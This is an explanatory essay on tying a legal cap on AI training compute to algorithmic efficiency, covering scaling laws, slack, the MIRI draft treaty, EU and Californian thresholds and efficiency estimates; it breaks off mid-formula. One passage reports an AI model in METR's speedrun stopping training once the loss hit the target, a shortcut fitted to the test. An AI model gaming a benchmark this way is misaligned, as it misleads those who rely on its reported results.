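# Measuring algorithmic efficiency well enough to adjust a cap on AI training compute

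## What does it mean to tie a compute cap to algorithmic efficiency?

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model. Governments could set the cap as a single number, and inspectors could check a training run against it. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits stronger models every year. One remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. This requires estimating how much they have improved, and published estimates of the yearly rate differ by a factor of twenty.

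### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model works through data. These adjustments require arithmetic, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

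People often confuse this total with the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes chip speed the speedometer reading. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s a week, or about a thousand a year. Real clusters run below the rated speed, so they would take longer.

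A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers choose both numbers before a run starts, so they know roughly how much compute it will use.

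More compute has generally bought more capability, and scaling laws describe the pattern. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts text. A common form is

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, L₀ is a floor that no model gets below, and the other letters are constants. Raising N and D shrinks the last two terms and uses more compute. Loss falls smoothly along this curve. Abilities are less orderly: while OpenAI was developing GPT-3, the smaller models could hardly add or subtract, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and since every link is imperfect they call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Developers have bet heavily on the first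 two links all the same. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the end of 2023.

### Getting the same result with less

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, compared with the methods available at some base date. Ho and colleagues define a method as twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

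In 2022, researchers worked out a better scaling law, which implied that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculate that, for the largest language models of the time, training a smaller model on more data could reach the same loss with a half to a quarter of the FLOP, without any new hardware. Other efficiency gains come from new model designs, better training procedures and cleaner data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the improvement to data, which makes "algorithmic" a rather loose label.

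A developer can use an efficiency gain to reach the same performance with fewer resources, or to get more performance from the same resources. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the first the access effect and the second the performance effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. The performance effect erodes a fixed cap, because a developer training at the limit gets a better model each year. To offset that, regulators have to know the size of the access effect in FLOP.

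Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base date. It puts training runs from different years on one scale. If methods are five times as efficient as they were at the base date, a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why better chips do not loosen the cap

Better chips have also made training cheaper, and this trend is easy to confuse with gains in algorithmic efficiency. Pilz and colleagues distinguish hardware price performance, which determines how many operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, which determines how much performance those operations produce.

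Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a roughly 200-fold fall. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which explains a factor of four. The compute needed to reach that accuracy halved about every nine months, which explains a factor of about 40 over the four years. Together these give a factor of about 160, close to the observed fall, with most of it coming from better algorithms.

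Only that larger part matters to a cap counted in FLOP. A chip that is twice as fast finishes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in half the time, and on a cheaper chip the run costs less, but it still uses 10²⁵ FLOP and, with the same methods and data, the model is no better. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware lets more actors reach a compute threshold without changing how risky a model at that threshold is. Having more actors may well make the cap harder to enforce, but it isn't a reason to move the cap.

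A limit in dollars would loosen as hardware improved, and so would a limit on the number of chips if developers could swap in newer ones. Even if the chip model stayed the same, better methods would let developers do more with the same number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100 chips in 2022. If efficiency triples every year, the same model needs only about 1,000 of those chips two years later.

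### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most existing rules that mention training compute, including the EU's AI Act, use reporting thresholds. Above the threshold, a developer has to notify an authority, test the model or take similar steps, but may still go ahead with training. A cap prohibits training runs that use more than a set amount of compute.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a regime in which states prohibit training above a set level of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and lower the level if better methods would allow a catastrophically dangerous model to be trained below it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", partly built into the chips, that would stop runs above a limit. A cap can also mean a limit on all the operations an actor may use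 in a period, including experiments, as discussed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). That paper counts how many past innovations researchers could have developed under various limits, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap should therefore not be expected to stop the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective.

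A cap needs a more accurate efficiency estimate than a reporting threshold does, because a developer wrongly placed above a cap has to give up the model, while one wrongly placed above a threshold only does some unnecessary testing. Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger light duties that are easy to revise, and that compute should serve as a first filter, with further requirements based on tests of the model itself. This is a fair objection to capping compute at all.

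Supporters of a cap answer that tests come too late or miss too much. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that tests for dangerous capabilities can catch failures nobody has thought of. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, and that no one knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. If they are right, the decision whether to allow a model has to come before training, when compute is one of the few things an inspector can know about it. If a badly set cap then allowed a dangerous model to be trained, nobody would be able to reliably undo the mistake.

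### The indexing rule

An indexed cap follows a simple formula:

cap at time t = original cap ÷ E(t)

Here E(t) is algorithmic efficiency at time t relative to the base date, so it starts at 1. The formula holds the cap fixed in effective compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes such limits, for example 10²⁵ FLOP of 2023-level effective compute, and compares them to prices adjusted for inflation.

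Suppose the original cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. Barnett reports estimates of efficiency growth ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, and the high one from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works.

| Efficiency growth | Compute needed halves every | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
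|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60× a year | 2 months | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The two caps differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two. At two years, the higher cap is equivalent to about 5,900 A100s running for a week, and the lower cap to about 15 A100s running for a week.

Suppose regulators adjust the cap for efficiency gains of 3× a year when the true rate is 60×. After two years, a developer could legally train with 400 times the effective compute that the cap was meant to allow. If regulators instead assumed 60× and the true rate was 3×, the cap would forbid training runs smaller than those in which GPT-3's predecessors learned arithmetic, with no gain in safety.

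Adjusting the cap with a perfect E(t) would hold capability constant, but risk could still change. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of efficiency gains as the fastest rate at which a threshold might have to fall. Society may get better at defending itself against models of a given capability, in which case a slower reduction, or none, would keep risk constant.

### Slack

Slack is how many times looser an indexed cap is than intended because its efficiency estimate is wrong or out of date. It equals true efficiency divided by the estimate used in the formula.

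If methods are now four times as efficient as at the base date, but the regulators' latest estimate is from six months ago, when they were only twice as efficient, the regulators will set the cap at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10²⁴. A run at the legal limit then has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, double the 10²⁵ that the original cap allowed, so slack is 2. If the regulators had also underestimated efficiency six months ago, at 1.6 times the base level instead of 2, slack would be 2.5, because the effects of the error and the delay multiply. An estimate that is too high gives slack below 1, which makes the cap tighter than intended.

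### What the index needs

E(t) has no value until the parties agree on what performance to hold fixed. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which measure to use, or on when in a model's lifecycle to take it. Loss changes smoothly with compute but is an indirect measure of what a model can do in the world, while benchmark scores are more direct but easier to game. Improvements applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance by as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If the parties measure loss before those improvements, E(t) does not reflect them, and the cap stays the same while the finished systems get stronger. The parties must also count FLOP the same way. The EU's rules include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main run.

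How much error is tolerable depends on the distance between the cap and the level regulators consider dangerous. If they believe that danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute and set the cap at 10²⁵, they can tolerate an error of up to a factor of 10. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial margin for this reason. But if regulators project efficiency growth of 3× a year and the true rate is 60×, a tenfold margin lasts only about nine months. They could keep the error from compounding by measuring E(t) again at each revision instead of projecting a growth rate, though each new measurement would have its own error.

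The cap needs to be adjusted soon after efficiency improves, because even an exact measurement leaves slack if it arrives late. A six-month delay leaves slack of a factor of 1.7 if efficiency grows 3× a year, and 7.7 if it grows 60×. The delay is the time before outsiders can see a gain that a laboratory is already using, plus the time officials take to change the cap. Heim and Koessler suggest reviewing thresholds at least every couple of months, but at the 60× rate, slack would double between reviews.

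**The rule needs data that the parties trust.** Data-centre operators can count the operations in a run without seeing how the model works, so an outsider can check whether a developer kept to the cap. To check E(t), the outsider has to know how much performance the newest methods get from each FLOP, which developers treat as a trade secret. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing effective compute could reveal a company's algorithmic progress to its competitors. In 2024 they advised regulators against using it, largely because outsiders would struggle to measure it. Under a treaty, governments would face the same difficulty, since Barnett expects states to accept lasting restraint only when they are confident that their rivals are complying. Developers hold the best evidence about E(t), but sharing it lowers their own cap.

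## Which laws and proposals would adjust the limit, and how?

An indexed cap needs someone with the authority to change it, and rules about when to do so and on what evidence. The most detailed draft of a cap and the best-known laws with reporting thresholds all allow for changes, but none contains a formula that ties the limit to algorithmic efficiency or names a way to estimate that efficiency. Officials would have to choose each new number by judgement, and under the laws it is unclear whether better algorithms should lower or raise it.

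### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely. It has four limits, which Scher and colleagues call best guesses.

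| Limit | Amount | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | States prohibit the training run |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | States prohibit further training of an existing model |
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Cluster size | 16 H100 chips, or equivalent | The owner has to keep the chips in a monitored facility |

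Training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and lower-precision operations count in full. The separate post-training limit exists because, by mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these are public and nobody can withdraw them, but states could still prevent large modifications. Post-training methods may improve at a different pace from pretraining methods, in which case this limit would need its own efficiency estimate.

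The Strict Threshold is slightly below the compute of leading models in August 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, but they chose it with mid-2025 algorithms in mind. They warn that models trained at the limit will be more capable, potentially much more so, by the time any agreement takes effect.

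The growth rates that Barnett reports give an idea of how much the cap would need to fall. Suppose negotiators in December 2026 wanted a cap equivalent to 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of August 2025. If efficiency had grown 3× a year, they would need to set the cap at about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If it had grown 60× a year, they would need about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold, so a developer could train a model as strong as the draft originally allowed without telling anyone.

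Better algorithms also weaken the limit on cluster size. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so using undeclared chips to break the compute cap would be impractical. But if methods became nine times as efficient, which takes two years at 3× a year, the same chips could match the original two-year run in about 80 days. Lowering the compute cap wouldn't prevent this, because nobody monitors a cluster that small. To make the run take two years again, regulators would have to lower the cluster limit to fewer than two H100s.

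The chip limit probably couldn't be lowered enough to keep pace with algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and the only reduction they mention is from sixteen chips to eight. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that reduction would offset less than eight months of progress.

### Who could lower the limits, and on what evidence

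The draft puts a Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, in charge of the numerical limits. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, oversees it. Ordinarily, the technical body proposes a change and either country can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the FLOP limits or the cluster size immediately. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either country can veto that approval.

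The consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits, which is why Scher and colleagues like it, but it also lets one country block a permanent reduction. A fixed cap becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve, so a country that wants a looser cap only has to veto the lower one. A country whose developers are furthest ahead in efficiency would have the most to gain from a veto.

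Article XIII allows the technical body to run tests of its choice on models trained within the limits, and the results inform whether the limits need revising. The articles do not specify a measure of performance to hold fixed, a method for converting test results into FLOP, or a timetable for testing.

The technical body would at least have much better data than regulators have today. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to give the body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the compute. The body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. With enough models trained at known amounts of compute, its staff could work out how much capability each amount produces and repeat the measurement every year.

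However, the tests would measure the efficiency of approved techniques only. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the code against it. A state that had secretly found a better method would be unlikely to submit it for approval, so the tests would miss the techniques each side worried about most, those its rival was hiding.

The list could also make estimation easier. The technical body could compare a proposed technique with the existing ones before approving it, and lower the cap to offset any efficiency gain. Comparing two training methods is much less work than estimating progress across an industry. The draft doesn't require such a comparison, but one would fit the procedure.

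### Restricting the research instead

Scher and colleagues want states to stop most algorithmic improvement, rather than rely on lowering the cap to keep up with it. Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute they need. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into methods for training outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities. For the most dangerous topics, states would also prohibit funding, teaching and publishing.

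They have three reasons. Ordinary progress of 3× a year would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and monitoring those may be impossible and would certainly be objectionable. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design behind current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Finally, researchers might find an approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods.

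Jumps in efficiency are a particular problem for an indexed cap. If efficiency grows steadily at 3× a year and regulators know the rate, they can allow for it between measurements. But an innovation like the transformer could produce slack of 7.2 as soon as developers started using it, even if regulators had measured efficiency perfectly the week before.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their closest precedent for a ban is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is compatible with free speech.

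To check compliance, officials from the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group that matters most to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. A large secret programme would therefore be hard to staff without anyone noticing. The authors admit that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

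If the ban worked, efficiency would stay close to its level at the base date, the cap would rarely need to change, and efficiency estimates would mainly show whether the ban was working. If the ban only slowed research, regulators would still have to adjust the cap as efficiency improved, but without the published papers that outsiders now use to follow the field.

### Other proposals for a cap

Barnett bases his regime on this agreement and thinks governments would need to restrict some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. That seems right, since nobody can make researchers forget a method they have read about.

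Barnett would lower the cap when developers could train a catastrophically dangerous model below it, rather than with every gain in efficiency. This would avoid pointless reductions while the permitted models were still harmless. But he also points out that nobody knows what an AI system will be able to do before someone has trained it, so a regulator who waited for proof of danger would act only after a dangerous model existed. He therefore recommends acting early, though he offers no procedure for choosing the new cap and no preferred estimate within his range of 3× to 60×.

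*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The nuclear treaty is a poor model for a number that has to change often, because states have never amended it. The chemical treaty is more useful because, as Scher and colleagues note, it has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. Any cap meant to change as algorithms improve would need something similar.

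### Laws with reporting thresholds

The main laws that mention training compute show how governments handle a number they expect to go out of date, though these laws do not prohibit large runs.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission must amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the article lists algorithmic improvements among the developments to consider. The Commission does so through delegated acts, which it adopts itself under powers given by the legislators. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official version of the text as at 27 July 2026, still has 10²⁵ FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had just changed other parts of the Act but not this article.

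Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The new threshold takes effect only if neither objects, but it can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission early that they won't object.

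The Commission can also act without changing the threshold. On its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, it can place a model below the threshold in the same category if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It could do this, for example, with a very strong model trained using 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap doesn't allow this kind of case-by-case correction, because the decision has to come before there is a model to examine.

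California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the legislature would have to pass a new law.

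The Department's instructions also favour a plain count of operations over effective compute. The Department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Effective compute does badly on all three. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can count FLOP before training but can only forecast a model's performance, and such forecasts are unreliable.

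The United States briefly had a federal threshold as well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace this threshold with technical conditions and update them regularly, but the order gave no criteria for doing so. The original number was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

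### Should the number go down or up?

Article 51(3) of the AI Act and most of the arguments about efficiency could justify either raising or lowering the threshold, depending on which models it is meant to cover.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access and performance effects with developers on different budgets. The developer with the most compute reaches a new capability first. As methods improve, a developer with a moderate budget reaches it too, but by then the largest developer has used the same methods to build something considerably better.

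Suppose the capability requires 10²⁵ FLOP. The large developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and the smaller one with 3 × 10²⁴, so only the large developer's model has it. Methods then become four times as efficient. The smaller developer's effective compute rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for the capability, and the large developer's rises to 4 × 10²⁶. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, meant to cover models with the capability, now misses the smaller developer's model. To cover every such model, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

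But the large developer is still 33 times ahead in effective compute. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) makes the same distinction for training data and models an efficiency gain as if everyone had received more data. When everyone's resources grow by the same factor, their ranking stays the same. Regulators who mainly worry about abilities no one has seen before should therefore watch the leading developers, and need not lower the threshold. They may want to raise it as the largest runs grow.

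Heim and Koessler think regulators may have to choose between keeping the threshold at one level of capability and limiting how many developers it covers. Lowering the threshold at the pace of efficiency gains achieves the first aim, but it brings in start-ups and universities, which have less money for compliance, and gives the authorities more developers to supervise. Heim and Koessler therefore also count efficiency gains as a possible reason to raise the threshold. However, small developers come into scope when chips get cheaper or the threshold falls, not when algorithms alone improve. The extra burden is thus a reason not to lower the threshold by the full efficiency gain, and a weaker reason to raise it.

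The AI Act seems to favor raising its compute threshold, even though it refers to algorithmic improvements. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read this as a frontier that moves over time. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. California's Department of Technology must likewise aim for a definition that covers frontier models.

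The two aims soon lead to very different thresholds. If the threshold starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency grows 3× a year and the largest training runs grow 4× a year, then after two years a threshold that follows capability would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One that follows the frontier would be 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 144 times higher. Regulators who agreed on the efficiency estimate but not on the aim could therefore move the threshold in opposite directions.

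Heim and Koessler also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying ten times below the largest training run so far. Regulators could operate it using only compute records. This works for reporting duties but not for a cap, because a cap that nobody may exceed stops the largest run from growing. The cap then never moves, while the models trained under it keep getting better.

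The case for lowering is much stronger for a cap, because its purpose is to keep everyone below a certain capability. The objection about small developers still applies, since a falling cap would eventually prohibit runs that universities can afford, and a ban would harm them more than paperwork would. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body authorise larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Evidence that the prohibited models are harmless, or better methods of making them safe, would be good reasons to raise a cap, but efficiency gains would not.

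### How much slack the procedures would add

If a government used one of the slower procedures to adjust an indexed cap, the cap would become too loose as algorithms improved before the new limit took effect, even if the efficiency estimate was perfect when the procedure began.

| Procedure | Wait | Slack at 3× a year | Slack at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change under the MIRI draft | None | 1 | 1 |
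| EU delegated act | 3 months | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| EU delegated act with extension | 6 months | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| California recommendation and ordinary bill | 12 months | 3 | 60 |

The European figures do not include the time the Commission needs to consult experts and draft the act. The Californian figure is based on the Department making its recommendation on 1 January, the legislature passing a bill the same year and the law taking effect the following January. If a new method appeared just after a recommendation, almost another year could pass before the Department made its next one.

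If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the delay of a European-style procedure would be tolerable for a cap set a reasonable margin below the dangerous level, but hardly if it improves 60× a year. Governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing on a schedule of reductions in advance or, as in the MIRI draft, by letting an official lower the limit and obtain approval afterwards.

Suppose a laboratory reports a method that seems to cut the compute needed for training by a factor of two on one test and a factor of ten on another. The Director-General can use the emergency power to set a new cap the same day. The United States and China then have thirty days to agree on which test to believe, but the draft doesn't include an agreed measure for deciding.

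## How is algorithmic efficiency estimated, and how wide are the error bars?

To resolve a dispute like that, both governments would have to agree on how to estimate algorithmic efficiency. Researchers can rerun old and new methods against a fixed target and compare the compute each one needs. They can fit a scaling law to published models, with terms that let efficiency grow over time. Or they can combine many benchmarks into one capability score and compare it with training compute. The central estimates range from about 1.6× to 60× a year, and some individual estimates have error bars wider than that entire range.

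### Rerunning methods against a fixed target

The most direct approach is to pick a level of performance, train with an old method and a new one until each reaches it, and divide the compute the old method used by the compute the new one used. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classification in 2020, with the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed, or a halving about every 16 months.

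Many researchers report halving times, but an indexed cap is easier to discuss in factors per year:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 16 months gives 2^0.75, or about 1.7× a year.

The estimate depends on the task. Ho and colleagues cite another comparison by Hernandez and Brown, in which a transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute, a gain of about 4× a year. The estimate also depends on the performance target, because an old method can reach an easy target with a little extra compute but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one.

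The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, applies the same idea to language models. Contestants compete to train a small model on web text to a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. They may change the model's design, the training procedure and the software, but must use eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. Together they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

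The speedup averaged about 6× a year over 23 months, but most of the gain came early. METR reports that training time fell by 57% from January 2025 onwards, a 2.3× speedup in about fifteen months, or 2× a year. The first eight months must therefore have brought a speedup of about 14×.

An earlier note by METR (2026) explains much of the difference. It traces the source of each idea behind the 31-fold total speedup reached by March 2026. Techniques copied from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, those adapted from existing work for a factor of 3, and those the contestants invented for a factor of 1.6. Most of the first 20 records came from copied or adapted techniques. The contest started from a fairly basic program, so its early pace mainly shows how quickly contestants caught up with published research.

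The speedrun also measures time, whereas a cap limits operations. One record came from improving how the program reads from the chip's memory. A change like that shortens the run by making better use of the chip, even if the number of operations stays the same, so an indexed cap should not be adjusted for it.

METR cites two analyses that try to separate the effects, both starting from OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Both find that FLOP efficiency improved by only about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, but they differ on how much other improvements contributed. Parker Whitfill estimates that training time on fixed hardware fell 707-fold in total, roughly 20 times what seven years of FLOP efficiency gains at that rate would explain. Hans Gundlach estimates that cost fell about 75-fold, and in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* he concludes that gains other than savings in FLOP are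 relatively minor. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, it is hard to say how far measurements of training time overstate the gain in FLOP efficiency, which is the gain that matters to a cap.

Costs are an even less suitable measure. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated that matching GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests cost about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5× a year. By his figures, chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24, while the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. An H100 also performs far more operations in an hour than the chips OpenAI used in 2019, so the saving in FLOP was smaller than 220-fold.

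A regulator could run a contest like the speedrun cheaply. METR estimates that contestants spent about 1,650 hours on it in total, worth around $250,000 at a junior AI researcher's salary. Each training run now takes under two minutes, but the times vary enough that one lucky run can look like progress, so checking a record requires averaging many runs. METR had several AI models work on the contest, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to find improvements that disappeared when METR repeated the runs.

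The contest also needs someone to decide which changes to accept. Another model saved time by stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target, and the contest's maintainer said he would reject that change because it was too closely fitted to this one test. Any fixed target would give similar opportunities to developers who wanted to look efficient or inefficient.

The larger problem is that the speedrun is much smaller than the training runs a cap would limit. It started from a model with 124 million parameters. At their rated speed, eight H100s perform at most about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 85 seconds, some fifteen million times less than a run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP. METR warns that what works at this scale may not work for models with 100 billion parameters or more. Some of it does work in large models. Contestants invented Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters during training,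 and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it. But to measure Muon's benefit directly at the cap, someone would have to train a second model of the same quality without it, which takes even more compute, and hardly anyone would pay for that comparison at frontier scale.

### Fitting a scaling law that improves over time

Ho and colleagues relied mostly on other researchers' published results. They collected more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and tested 25 themselves. The method requires each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training data, and how well it predicts a standard text. They had all four for 231 models. The standard texts were two collections of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then kept at most three models from each paper, so that several versions of one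 model would not make the evidence look stronger than it was.

They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more useful every year:

loss = L₀ + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(d × (Y − Y₀))

N is the actual number of parameters, and D is the actual amount of data. Y is the model's publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and n and d are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. N_eff and D_eff are the effective amounts, which a developer using the methods of year Y₀ would have needed for the same result. The remaining letters are constants. A and B set how much loss comes from having too few parameters or too little data, and α and β set how quickly that loss shrinks as the amounts grow.

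If n is 0.35, for example, a model published two years after the reference year performs as if it had twice as many parameters. Because training compute is about six times N times D, effective compute grows at the rate n + d, which gives

halving time in years = ln 2 ÷ (n + d)

With n = 0.35 and d = 0.7, the halving time is 0.66 years, or about eight months.

If two models have the same size and the same amount of data but the newer one has a lower loss, the formula attributes the difference to the years between them. Such pairs are rare, so Ho and colleagues fitted the constants to all the models at once. They used a separate A and B for each text, and set L₀ to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it and including it did not change the halving time.

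They tried about 90 versions of the formula. To compare them, they fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the omitted model's loss, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to about 8 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14, which is equivalent to a factor of 2.8× per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×.

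This interval is calculated as if the preferred formula were correct. Other versions predicted the data just as well, with the best having an error of 0.0485 and the preferred one 0.0486. So Ho and colleagues also pooled the estimates from their ten best-fitting versions. The median barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. This corresponds to a yearly factor of 2.9×, with an interval of 1.6× to 256×.

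Converting halving times to yearly factors makes the short end of the interval matter much more than the long end. Shortening the halving time from 4.5 to 1.5 months raises the yearly factor from 6.3× to 256×, while lengthening it from 14.3 to 17.6 months lowers the factor only from 1.8× to 1.6×. An interval that looks moderately wide in months can therefore give almost no useful upper limit on how fast a cap would have to fall.

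Later work did not narrow the range. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives the same central estimate for this method, 3× a year, but with an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

These intervals may also miss a systematic error. Developers adopted better methods at the same time as they scaled up, so it is hard to separate the two effects in the fit. Whitfill shows in *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* that the estimate is too low if, within a given year, the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, and too high if they use the least. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's article and was joint first author of the original paper, accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as one-ninth of the paper's estimate. He calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

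The data cover 2012 to 2023, and the formula assumes one steady growth rate throughout, so the method gives only an average for the whole period. A regulator lowering a cap every year would need to know how much efficiency grew last year, and they could not get that from the average, even if its interval were narrow. Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot reliably measure progress over shorter periods or the effect of a single innovation. For example, their factor of 7.2 for the transformer has an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

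### Comparing a capability score with compute

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after the main training run, before developers make further improvements. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what finished models can do, but each benchmark is informative for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that

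score = σ(s × (C − D))

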